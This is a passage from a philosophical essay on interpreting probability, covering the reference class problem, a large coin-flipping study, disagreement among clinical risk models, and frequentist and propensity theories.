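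The slip makes little practical difference, because the bound is very loose. Suppose every forecast is either 0 or 1 and every one is wrong, so that the errors are as large as possible. If 60% of them are too high and 40% too low, the average error is 0.2, but fewer than 2% of samples of 200 have an average below 0.05. If all the forecasts are the same number, such as 0.62 for the pin, the errors take only two values, 1 apart, and the bound falls to exp(−9), or about 0.01%.

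### From most samples to this one

The counting is correct. It is harder to justify the step from "most samples resemble the population" to "this sample probably does".

Critics of Williams and Stove objected that the inference from sample to population requires a random sample. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places where nobody sees them. Most large sets of ravens would still resemble the population, but the set people observe would not. Campbell and Franklin reply that people need only have no reason to suspect that a sample is unrepresentative; they don't need to know that it is random. If a dog fetches a ball from a barrel of 99 red balls and one white, people should expect a red one unless they have reason to think somebody trained the dog to avoid red.

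*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* shows why it isn't decisive to object that the first 1,000 throws can't be a random sample of all 100,000 because they include no later ones. Suppose a tube contains 99 white balls and one black, and you have to take the ball at the left-hand end. Your choice is completely fixed, but if someone chose the black ball's position at random, you should still be 99% confident of getting a white one. Similarly, the earliest throws are as good as a random sample to anyone who judges all 100,000 exchangeable. But exchangeability is an assumption that Williams hoped to do without. The essay concludes that Stove's argument needs some principle for treating possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one, and that such principles give conflicting answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

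Exchangeability isn't enough either. Suppose someone thinks every possible sequence of 100,000 results is equally probable. This makes the throws exchangeable, but it amounts to being certain that the rate is 0.5. Before the first throw, this person accepts Williams's counting and is more than 98% confident that the success rate in the first 1,000 throws will be within 0.05 of the rate in all 100,000. If 620 of the first 1,000 succeed, this person still expects 49,500 successes in the remaining 99,000. That would make the overall rate about 0.50, so this person is now almost certain that the sample is one of the rare unrepresentative ones.

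Campbell and Franklin could answer that such an opinion is unreasonable, and most people would agree. But the person has made no mistake in counting. To show that the person is wrong to ignore 620 successes, Williams needs a further premise about which initial opinions are reasonable. Anyone who accepts that premise can apply Bayes's theorem to the 1,000 throws without counting the other samples.

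## Which trials count as the same kind

The proportion was 0.62 over all the pin's throws and 0.70 over its throws onto felt, and a throw onto felt belongs to both classes. Venn saw that anything we might ask about has countless properties, so it belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things", and the frequency can differ from class to class. He asked how probable it was that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and consumptives have different survival rates.

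Venn also imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives. We can't tell from these statistics alone whether John Smith, an English consumptive, should go. If English consumptives make up less than a tenth of each group, both statistics could be true whether Madeira helps all of them or none.

Hans Reichenbach called this "the problem of the reference class". He recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. When statistics exist for two classes but not for their overlap, as with Smith, he advised collecting more data on the overlap.

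A trial can belong to several classes with different frequencies. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether we class him with the whole crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians.

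In this example, Alfred certainly paid, although none of the three frequencies would suggest that. Nine payers are Scouts and two are Canadians, but there are only ten payers, so at least one of them is both, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would return because the totals would not determine whether Alfred paid.

### Is there a right class?

In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguished two versions of the problem. In the epistemological version, people don't know which class to use, and more research can help. In the metaphysical version, no class is uniquely right, so Smith has no single probability of reaching sixty-one, just as there is no single distance to Paris without a starting point. More research can't help with that.

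Hájek called his paper "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" because many philosophers thought only frequentists had to worry about the problem. People who count equally likely cases must first decide what the cases are. As Dawid points out, two tossed coins could give three cases (no heads, one or two), or four if order matters. People who believe in physical tendencies have to specify the set-up that has the tendency, and "flipping a coin" is a different set-up from "flipping a coin that starts heads up".

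A subjective probability avoids the problem if a person's opinions only have to be consistent. But then Smith can choose almost any number, and the theory gives him no guidance. If a reasonable person's opinion has to follow the known frequencies, Smith must again decide which frequencies to use.

Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, we shouldn't expect a probability that Smith will reach sixty-one, only a probability given a description of him, such as a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Höltgen replies that even this description doesn't fix a number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for it. That is a fair point about practice, but someone could add the choice of table to the condition. They would then have to explain why that table is the right one for Smith.

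### Karl, Sam and Angelina Jolie

Karl, the student whom Dawid modelled with an urn, also illustrates how one trial can belong to two good classes with different frequencies. Suppose many students take many exams, and you know nothing in advance that distinguishes one student or exam from another. Karl has failed 10% of a large number of other exams, and 40% of the other students have failed Statistics. Either figure would be the right probability that Karl fails Statistics if it were the only one you had learned, but neither is right when you know both.

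One way to combine Karl's failure rate with the failure rate in Statistics is to compare each with the overall failure rate, say 20%. Karl's odds of failing an exam are 1 to 9, which is 4/9 of the overall odds of 1 to 4. If Karl's ability reduces the odds of failure by about the same factor in every exam, his odds of failing Statistics are 4/9 of the usual 2 to 3, which gives a probability of about 0.23. But the factor may vary by subject, since Karl may be good at history and bad at mathematics. Dawid mentions a general way to use all the students' results, but it relies on advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out.

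His next example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. A statistician could find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise, and use their death rate as his risk. Adding or dropping a trait changes the rate. Imrey and Dawid call such a rate an "individualized risk", to avoid suggesting that it belongs to Sam alone.

Dawid calls the limit that the rate might approach, as the statistician matches Sam on more and more traits, Sam's "deep" risk. He doubts that this limit exists. He sees no clear reason why the rates should settle, and little evidence that they do. The evidence would also be hard to get, because if each yes-or-no trait halves the matching group, 20 traits will reduce a million people to about one, leaving only Sam.

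Dawid applies the same doubt to a coin. Given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1. One reply is that nobody meant that much detail, and that the probability might settle at a more ordinary level of description. Dawid has some sympathy with this reply but finds it vague, and adds that even if it worked for coins, that would not show it works for Sam.

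The actress Angelina Jolie had to make a decision using a number of this sort. She wrote in the *New York Times* in 2013 that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". She had a preventive double mastectomy. Dawid thinks the number came from the Myriad Genetics website, which listed "risks of up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2.

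If so, the figure was the top of a range that covered two genes. It also counted cancers from birth to 70, but Jolie had already reached 37 without cancer. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat the figure as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided we understand that the risk depends on how her doctors classified her and which figures they used. On his account, a doctor who used another table and told her 60% could also have been right.

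### The side a coin starts on

A coin is a good test of whether probabilities settle, because people can toss it as often as they like. Bartoš and colleagues set out to test a 2007 prediction by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery that a flipped coin would land with the side that faced up at the start facing up again about 51% of the time. A flipped coin usually wobbles, and according to the 2007 model, the wobble makes it spend more of its flight with that side up.

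Forty-eight people flipped coins of 44 kinds. Five students supplied 75,036 flips for their bachelor's theses, 35 people added 203,440 at "marathons" of up to 12 hours, and volunteers found through Twitter supplied the rest. They flipped in sequences of about 100. Each person chose the first starting side at random, and the side facing up after each flip became the starting side for the next. They caught the coin in the hand, repeated the flip if they dropped it, and filmed themselves.

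The coins came up heads 175,421 times in 350,757 flips, or 50.0%. They landed with the same side up as before the flip 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%.

The probability of heads is about 0.508 if the coin starts heads up and 0.492 if it starts tails up. When the two starting positions are equally common, these average to 0.5, so the overall frequency of heads does not show the effect of starting position. Someone who bet on the starting side at even money would win about 15 more bets than they lost in every thousand.

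Results also differed between flippers, whose coins landed on the starting side between 48.7% and 60.1% of the time. The person with 60.1% made 2,800 flips. Chance gives a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points over that many flips, so luck can't explain a result more than nine points above the average of 50.8%. Another person got 49.3% in 14,324 flips, which is too low for someone with a true rate of 50.8% but consistent with no bias. The bias tended to shrink as people practised.

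The probability that the next flip lands heads is 0.500 if we know nothing else, 0.508 if we know that the coin starts heads up, and about 0.6 if we also know that the most biased flipper is flipping it. For most of the other flippers, knowing who is flipping changes the probability by only a percentage point or two. It took 350,757 flips to measure these differences. Sam's risk of dying probably varies much more with the information we include.

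### Narrow classes and small ones

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics is sensible in many cases. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so guessing from race alone that he was an attendant might have been statistically reasonable. But every attendant wore a uniform, and she could see that Franklin didn't. A narrower class that took account of clothes would have given the right answer.

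Narrowing has a cost when it leaves too few cases. Suppose a narrow class has n trials and a rate r, and a much larger class has a rate that differs from it by d. The narrow class gives the smaller squared error, on average, when

n > r(1 − r)/d².

For the pin, the rate is 0.70 on felt and 0.54 on the bare table, so d is 0.16 and the formula gives 8.2. Nine throws onto felt are therefore a better guide to the next throw onto felt than a million throws onto the table. If the two rates differed by only 0.02, it would take more than 525 throws onto felt to give a better guide.

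Suppose an insurer has records of 100,000 men of Sam's age, and each trait it matches him on halves the group. The true death rate is 1% a year for the whole group and 2% for the men who match him on all ten available traits. The table is based on the assumption that this gap closes as the insurer adds traits, and it gives all errors in percentage points.

| Traits matched | Men left | Gap from the ten-trait rate | Standard deviation due to chance | Typical total error |
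|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1,562 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 391 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 98 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Using four traits gives the best estimate here. A class defined by all ten matches Sam on every trait, but its 98 men are too few to be of much use for estimating his risk. There is a 14% chance that none of them died, in which case the insurer would put Sam's risk at zero.

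The insurer can't fill in the third column. Working out the gap would require an accurate death rate for the 98 men, and if the insurer had that, it wouldn't need the other classes. So whether statistics count as "reliable" depends on someone's judgement of how much the remaining traits matter. The choice of class also depends on the order in which the insurer matches traits. Matching on smoking and exercise first gives a different class from matching on diet and drinking first, and either might be the narrowest class that is large enough.

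### Borrowing from neighbouring classes

Statisticians usually avoid choosing one class. They combine several, and give each a weight that depends on how much data it has. The coin flippers make a convenient example. To estimate one person's rate of landing on the starting side, we can use

estimate = w × (own proportion) + (1 − w) × (average over people), where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the person's number of flips, and k is r(1 − r) divided by the variance of people's true rates. If those rates are nearly the same, k is large and a person's own record gets little weight.

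Based on the results that Bartoš and colleagues list for each person, the true rates seem to have an average of 51.0% and a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. This makes k, the number of flips at which a person's own record should get half the weight, about 800. The estimate for someone who got 50.4% in 701 flips would be 50.7%, and the estimate for the person who got 60.1% in 2,800 flips would be about 58%.

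But that one person has a large effect on k. Without them, the spread between people falls to about 1.2 points and k rises to about 1,800. The formula also works best when the true rates follow a bell curve, and a group with one flipper at 60% and dozens near 50% doesn't look much like that. Pooling means we no longer have to choose a class, but we have to assume how the classes are related. This is usually an improvement, since data can show that the assumption is wrong, but 48 people are not many to test it with.

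One reason to pool data from different categories is to avoid extreme probability estimates. Imrey and Dawid's example from the dispute over violence prediction is a table of 608 offenders, 192 of whom (31.6%) committed another violent act. A risk score sorts them into nine categories, and the proportion who reoffended rises from 0% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest. A court that took these proportions at face value would have to treat reoffending as impossible for new offenders in the lowest category and certain for those in the highest. A model that makes the risk rise smoothly with the score would give less extreme estimates, because it also uses data from the other categories.

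Researchers can also easily overestimate how much a trait matters. Dawid discusses a 2013 study of released offenders, which found a 52% chance of rearrest for those with low activity in a certain brain region during a test, and 31% for those with high activity. Critics re-analysed the data, testing the predictions on people whose results had not gone into the model, and found that adding the brain measurement improved accuracy by less than 3%. A trait that separates past cases well may do so partly by luck, especially if the researchers tried several traits.

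### Different risks for the same patients

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the choice of method still matters with enough data and a flexible model. Using the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England, they compared 19 models that predict a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years. All except Framingham, an older American score, used the same predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure.

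The models were about equally good by the usual measure, the C statistic, which was about 0.87 for all of them. The C statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who later falls ill than to one who doesn't. But the models gave individual patients very different risks. QRISK3, a formula developed from British health records, gave some patients risks of 9.5% to 10.5%. For the same patients, one version of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network gave risks of 2.4% to 7.2%.

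Differences between models could change treatment. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a risk threshold of 7.5%, and 57.8% of them would fall below it under another model.

Part of the explanation is a mistake in several of the models. Many patients move away or die of something else before the ten years are up, and these models counted them as having stayed healthy, so they predicted risks that were too low. The C statistic didn't reveal this because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks the patients, so halving everybody's predicted risk wouldn't change it.

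But the mistake doesn't explain all the variation between models. When Li and colleagues left out the patients with incomplete records, the size of the risks changed but the models still varied as much. Adding more predictors didn't make them agree better either. This is some support for Dawid's doubt about deep risk, although models can disagree for reasons unrelated to whether the underlying frequencies settle.

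More recently, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* and *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* report similar disagreements. The first covers deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The second covers the risk of death among covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals, where the models' accuracy also varied between groups of patients.

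*Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* reports more reassuring results. Many of its models gave the same patient very different probabilities, but they usually put more than 70% of patients on the same side of the decision threshold. How reassuring this is depends on how many patients the models flag, because two models that each flagged 10% of patients at random would agree on 82% of all patients.

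*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends reporting a range for each patient as well as a single number, because developers often build models from too little data. A range would help with small samples, but the sample in the English data was enormous, and a range calculated within one model would not necessarily include another model's estimate.

### Using disagreement to correct the models

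Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for large numbers of people. They call a model consistent with a class if its predictions for that class are roughly calibrated. Two models can be consistent with every class checked so far and still disagree. But the people they disagree about form a new class, and if one model gives much higher predictions throughout that class, the two models can't both be consistent with it.

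Suppose two models give different risks for 10,000 patients, averaging 10% in one model and 5% in the other. If 900 of the patients fall ill, the observed rate is 9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so the second model's average is clearly too low. Its makers can add four percentage points to its prediction for each of these patients. If a model's average error in a group is Δ, correcting it reduces the mean squared error in that group by Δ², here 0.04² or 0.0016. The squared error can't go below zero, so if each correction must have a minimum size and cover a minimum share of patients, the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two models' predictions seldom differ by much.

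This works only with enough people. If the models gave different risks for only 50 patients, one would predict 5 cases and the other 2.5, and the outcome would probably not rule out either. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single individual such as Alfred. Two corrected models may also give the same risks because neither uses a trait that matters, and a third model that uses it could give different risks.

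Their argument changes how we should read the English study. When many patients get 10% from one model and 5% from another, researchers can check how many of those patients fell ill, so we shouldn't conclude that both numbers are legitimate. Li and colleagues did something like this when they compared the models' predictions with observed rates, and the results counted against the models that ignored missing follow-up.

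### A 30% chance of rain

Weather forecasters usually give probabilities without stating the reference class. Dawid summarizes a 2005 survey by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The standard meaning is that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. New York was the only city where most people chose this. In the European cities, the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the second was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

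Several people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you saw 100 clouds, 30 of them would be black. Some people in Amsterdam thought the number described how much rain would fall. A young woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

Most of these answers are good interpretations of "30%" as a proportion. The people who gave them counted the wrong things, but the forecast didn't specify what to count. A forecaster could clear up most of the confusion about hours and areas by adding "of days like this one". But someone would still have to decide which days are like this one, and forecasters who use different measurements will not pick the same days.

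### Choosing a class for a purpose

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, the point of a probability is to help predict how many events in some set will occur, so a forecaster should start from the set that matters and choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on it.

An insurer that charges every man of fifty the same premium needs to know how many of them will die, but not which of them smoke. A doctor deciding which of the same men should take a drug needs accurate probabilities for smokers and non-smokers separately. The insurer and the doctor can both be using correct probabilities, even though they give the same man different risks.

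Legal decisions may also need a probability that can be checked. Dawid considers a prisoner, Cain, who is applying for parole. A detailed assessment could take account of everything special about Cain, but it would be hard to check, and Dawid warns that experts can be very confident in such judgements without being accurate. He suggests that it may be better to use a few simple characteristics, which the law could list. The resulting probability would leave out some facts about Cain, but there would be enough similar prisoners to test it on.

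Sometimes more than one method still suits the purpose. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day will get the total number of rainy days right, and so will one who correctly says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest. Höltgen agrees that the more informative forecasts are better, so narrow classes are again preferable, and their shortage of data is again a problem. His approach is most useful for ruling methods out. For example, an average over all men of fifty doesn't help in choosing which of them to treat, however many records it is based on.

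Justifying the use of a long-run frequency also requires a set of decisions, and some people face only one. Höltgen concedes that for a few decisions with very high stakes, such as a choice of breast cancer treatment, it may be too much to expect the totals to match the predictions. A company that insures thousands of women with BRCA1 mutations can count the cancers and revise its figures. Angelina Jolie, who has a BRCA1 mutation, could have only one outcome, and she had surgery to prevent cancer.

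## The case for calling the probability physical

Von Mises could have accepted 87% as a fact about a large group of women with BRCA mutations, but not as Angelina Jolie's own risk. He thought probability theory described observable things and was no more metaphysical than geometry or mechanics. But he insisted that a single event has a probability only as a member of a well-defined sequence, never "by itself".

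### Why von Mises refused probabilities to single events

Part of von Mises's reason was that he wanted the theory to describe mass phenomena, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. He therefore declined to apply it to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, which concerns one isolated fact. People do call such things probable, but the theory need not cover them, just as physicists don't change their definition of "energy" to fit uses of the word that have nothing to do with physics.

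Unlike Napoleon, the next throw of the pin belongs to a series, and in fact to several. Von Mises pointed out that the same event can have different probabilities in different sequences. The philosopher Broad (1937) replied that this sort of argument is relevant to a different point. His example was a Mr Smith who has just turned 40. The reference class problem might mean that Smith has several probabilities of reaching 41, or one that we can't identify, but it doesn't follow that he has none.

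If a probability is defined as the limiting frequency in an endless series, one man's survival can't have a probability, even if he belongs to only one class. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the survival of a million men can't have one either, because a million is still finite.

Von Mises answered the complaint that real series are finite by pointing out that every straight line we meet is finite too, yet geometry uses infinite ones. This is a good defence of an idealized model, but the model fits less well as the series gets shorter. For a rate of 0.62, the standard deviation of the proportion is 0.0005 in a million throws, 0.015 in 1,000, 0.15 in ten and 0.49 in one. The change is gradual, so there is no obvious length at which a meaningful probability becomes meaningless.

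### Repeatable conditions and a stated precision

Vervoort defines probability using frequencies but doesn't require an endless series of trials. His definition specifies an object, such as the pin, a precision, δ, and the conditions of the experiment, including how someone throws the pin and the surface it lands on. The experiment shows "frequency stabilisation" if it is repeatable under the same conditions and the proportion of successes eventually stays within δ of a constant as the trials accumulate. Success has a probability only if the experiment shows this stabilisation, and the probability is the proportion of successes after enough trials, correct to within δ. According to Vervoort, the precision is typically about 1/√n for n trials, or 0.03 for 1,000 throws.

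This has some advantages over the original. The pin can have a probability of 0.70 on felt and 0.54 on a bare table because these are different conditions, so there is no need to decide which probability is the pin's own. Meteorologists can speak of probabilities even though the climate is changing, if the frequencies are steady enough for the precision they need. When conditions change too much for that, Vervoort suggests calling the proportions "quasi-probabilities".

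A probability in this sense belongs to a repeatable experiment, and Vervoort denies that it is a property of an individual event as such. He is still a realist about it. The speeds of the molecules in a gas have a definite distribution even when nobody observes them. His evidence for this is that everyone measures the same temperature.

The difficulty is in the words "enough trials". Suppose that the pin's rate is 0.62, the throws are independent, and we want the running proportion to stay within 0.032 of that rate. Even after 1,000 throws, there is about an 8% chance that it will later stray outside that range. So 1,000 throws may not be enough, and the thrower can't tell from the record. A longer record makes later straying less probable but never impossible. If we call a record long enough because straying has become very improbable, we are already using the concept of probability, which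 the definition was supposed to supply.

### Hájek's objections to actual frequencies

The philosopher Alan Hájek has collected fifteen arguments against each of two frequency theories. In *finite frequentism*, a probability is the proportion of successes in the trials that actually take place. In *hypothetical frequentism*, it is the limit that proportion would approach if the trials went on forever.

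Several objections to finite frequentism concern short series. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, so on this theory the coin was certain to land as it did. The theory also implies that a coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair. Even in a million tosses, a fair coin has only a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly half the time.

A frequentist who accepts an approximate match can answer the last two. In 1,000,001 tosses, 500,000 heads is close enough to one half for any practical purpose. The single toss is harder to account for. Von Mises would say it has no probability, which is consistent but means giving up a number that most people think they understand.

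Hájek also objects that finite frequentists find probabilities where there are none. He belongs to a class of four members: himself, the Eiffel Tower, the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Half of them are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability of being under seven feet tall is 1/2. Vervoort's definition handles this example well, since nobody can repeat an experiment that produces that class.

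His best objection, I think, for any frequentist to worry about, concerns a coin that nobody tosses.

A coin that nobody tosses has no frequency of heads, so on the finite theory it has no probability of heads, even though a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Vervoort's natural reply would be that the coin has a probability as long as someone could toss it repeatedly. But this reply relies on tosses that never happen, so Hájek's objections to hypothetical frequencies apply to it.

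### Hájek's objections to endless series

A real pin would wear out before it could be thrown endlessly. To say what would happen if it didn't wear out, we have to imagine a world with different laws of nature, and Hájek doubts there is any fact about what the results would be.

Vervoort replies that physicists use such statements all the time. Textbooks define the electric field at a point as the force per unit charge that would act on a tiny test charge placed there, and nobody thinks this makes electric fields unscientific. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the laws of electromagnetism determine the force on the test charge, but no law determines the results of the throws if they are a matter of chance. In that case, the most we can say is that the proportion would almost certainly approach 0.62, which is itself a statement about probability.

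A fair coin could also land heads forever, although this has probability zero. Hájek concludes that even an endless series can give the wrong probability. Von Mises would not have called this coin fair, because on his definition a coin whose limiting frequency of heads is 1 has a probability of heads of 1, whatever its shape. That reply is consistent, but it means that the coin's symmetry is only evidence about its probability and could be misleading.

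Hájek's third objection is that the limit depends on the order of the results. Suppose the limiting frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses is 1/2. Because there are infinitely many heads and tails, we can rearrange the same results so that a head appears only in every fourth place, and the limit becomes 1/4. The results also have an order in space, which may seem less natural than their order in time. If someone tosses the coin on a train that shunts back and forth, the order from west to east could give a different limit.

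Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, answers this well using the philosopher John Norton's distinction between approximations and idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of a real system, while an idealization is a separate and perhaps imaginary system. If an ellipsoid has two half-widths of 1 and we stretch it along its third axis, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. This is an excellent approximation for any very long ellipsoid. But the infinitely long shape is a cylinder, and if we reach the same cylinder by stretching a finite one, the ratio is 2. So the limit of the ratio is useful even though the infinite cylinder can mislead us about long ellipsoids.

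Steeger treats limiting frequencies in the same way, as approximations to the proportions in long but finite series, so nobody has to believe anything about an endless series. The ordering problem then disappears, because reordering 1,000 throws with 620 successes doesn't change the proportion.

The drawback is that probabilities are no longer quite physical. In Steeger's account, the world contains roughly stable frequencies, and probabilities approximately describe them. He limits the account to the objective probabilities that scientists use for repeated trials. The pin's 0.62 qualifies as a description of its throws, but that description doesn't explain what 0.62 would mean for throw 1,001 alone.

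### Can a tested model supply the missing probability?

Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, thinks that critics have confused frequentism with von Mises's version of it. He starts with a statistical model instead of a series. For the pin, the model consists of independent trials that each succeed with probability θ. The strong law of large numbers, which Borel proved for such trials in 1909, then gives

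P(the proportion of successes converges to θ) = 1.

On Spanos's interpretation, the probability of success is this limit, within a model that has passed tests against the data.

Dennis Lindley and others objected that this is circular. The proportion only *probably* approaches θ, so the definition of probability uses probability. Spanos replies that the law of large numbers is a theorem of pure mathematics about a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of sequences. The sequences whose proportions don't converge to θ form a set of size zero, and a mathematician can prove this without any view about what probability means in the world.

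That defends the theorem, but von Mises had already argued in 1940 that it was not enough. We have to choose a measure before we can say that a set has measure zero, and there are countless ways to choose one. Under the measure for θ = 0.62, nearly all sequences have a limiting frequency of 0.62, but those same sequences have measure zero under the measure for θ = 0.30. The theorem holds for both measures, so we can't use it to determine which one describes the pin.

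Spanos would settle this with data. The record has to look typical of what the model would produce, which the thrower can check with a runs test or similar methods. If the record alternated strictly between up and down, for example, the test would reject independence. Testing the conditions is better than assuming they hold, and it is how most applied statisticians work.

But rejecting a model because the results look untypical requires a further assumption. In 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, strict alternation has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as any other exact sequence. A statistician who sees it rejects the fair-coin model because very few sequences have close to 1,000 runs, and assumes that a result from such a small group won't turn up. Vervoort quotes Kolmogorov's version of this assumption, a rule that if an event has a very small probability, we can be practically certain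 it won't happen when the conditions occur only once. So Kolmogorov, whom Vervoort counts as a frequentist, needed a rule about single trials to connect probabilities with experience.

Spanos also rejects the charge that frequentists can't give probabilities to single events. In his model, the next toss of a coin lands heads with probability θ, and he sees no conceptual or technical difficulty in saying so. Formally he is right, because the model assigns θ to every trial, including the 1,001st, and a model with dependent trials could assign a different number after each result. But the model assigns θ to the next throw because the thrower assumed a constant rate, and no test of the first 1,000 throws can rule out a change on the next one. Running the model on a computer, as Spanos suggests, can produce any number of artificial throws, but they are evidence about the model, not the pin.

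Even if the model is correct, θ gets its meaning from a long-run frequency. We still need to know why that frequency should matter to someone who will throw only once.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised this problem in 1878, in "The Doctrine of Chances". A man has to draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal suffering. Obviously he should choose the first pack. But he can never repeat the draw, and if he draws the black card, it will not comfort him that 25 out of 26 people in his position would have drawn a red one.

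Kolmogorov's rule won't help him, because a 1 in 26 chance of disaster is far too large to ignore. He could argue that there are more red cards to draw and that he has no reason to expect one card over another, but this relies on a symmetry probability, which the pin doesn't have. We can make the puzzle purely about frequencies by replacing the packs with two irregular pins. In the long run, one lands point up in 25 throws out of 26 and the other in one out of 26. Most people would be just as sure which pin to throw.

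Peirce answered that a purely selfish man has no logical reason to prefer the first pack. Everyone dies after a finite number of risks, so nobody can count on their own results averaging out. A person can reason logically about probabilities only by caring about an unlimited community, whose risks go on after that person's death. If 26,000 people each drew once from the first pack, about 25,000 would be saved, compared with about 1,000 if they chose the second. Peirce therefore thought that logic required people to care about this community, to recognize that this interest could come before all others, and to hope that the community would last. He compared these to charity, faith and hope.

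This answer seems to get the man's motives wrong. Hilary Putnam, who discussed the puzzle in 1987, thought that a person facing torture would choose the better pack for their own sake, even if they were the last person alive. He concluded that the obligation to choose it is basic, and that we can't derive it from what would happen in a long run.

Reichenbach offered a less demanding version of Peirce's idea. A person makes many decisions over a lifetime, about money, health, journeys and so on. These decisions form a series even though no two are alike, and someone who always acts on the higher probability will usually be right more often. This is a good reason to act on frequencies in everyday life. But in Peirce's example, one bad draw brings an eternity of suffering, which the man's successes in all his other decisions couldn't outweigh.

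All of these answers except Putnam's justify the choice by what happens in other cases. Philosophers who find that unsatisfying have looked for something physical in the single draw.

### Propensities and Popper's loaded die

In 1910, Peirce suggested that a die has a "would-be", a property similar to a person's habit. Karl Popper developed a similar idea in the 1950s and called it *propensity*, meaning a physical tendency to produce a certain result. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about single events, such as the statement that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years.

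Popper's argument uses the example of a very long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time. A few of the throws, say three, use a fair die instead. Popper asked what the probability of a six is on one of those three throws.

The three throws belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4. In a million throws, the three fair ones reduce the expected number of sixes from 250,000 to 249,999.75, and in an endless series they don't affect the limit. Taken as a series of their own, the three throws can contain only zero, one, two or three sixes, so the frequency among them can't be 1/6. Yet nearly everyone would say that the probability of a six on each of them is 1/6.

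A frequentist can reply that these throws belong to another series, the one that would result if somebody kept throwing the fair die. Popper thought this reply conceded his point, because the frequentist is now choosing the series by looking at the physical set-up instead of asking which series the throws are actually in. In that case, the set-up has the probability, whether or not it ever produces a series.

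Vervoort's definition already includes this amendment, because the fair die and the loaded die are different test objects. The example therefore counts against von Mises's original theory more than against later ones.

Popper attributed the propensity to the whole set-up, whereas Peirce had attributed it to the die. The drawing pin example supports Popper's view. How often the pin lands point up depends on the surface it lands on, so its shape alone can't determine the tendency.

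### Single throws or long runs?

Philosophers who accept propensities disagree about what they are tendencies to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a fair die to illustrate Donald Gillies's distinction between two kinds of theory. On a *single-case* theory, such as Ronald Giere's, the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three on a given throw. On a *long-run* theory, which Gillies prefers, the die has a very strong tendency to land on three about a sixth of the time over many throws. Here 1/6 is part of the result the die tends to produce, rather than a measure of the tendency's strength.

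The single-case theory would give the pin thrower the right kind of number, but Gillies objects that nobody can test it. Suppose that every throw of the pin has a tendency of 0.62 to succeed. Suppose instead that 62% of the throws, in no particular order, are certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. The two hypotheses can lead to the same records, however long the thrower continues. A physicist might find out which is true by studying how the pin bounces, but nobody could tell from the results alone.

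The long-run theory is easier to test. If Gillies predicts that the pin will land point up about 62% of the time and it does so only 30% of the time in 10,000 careful throws, he is wrong for all practical purposes. But the theory gives no physical probability for a single throw, and Gillies treated probabilities for single events as subjective. A single-case propensity would answer the thrower's question about the next throw, but results can't confirm it.

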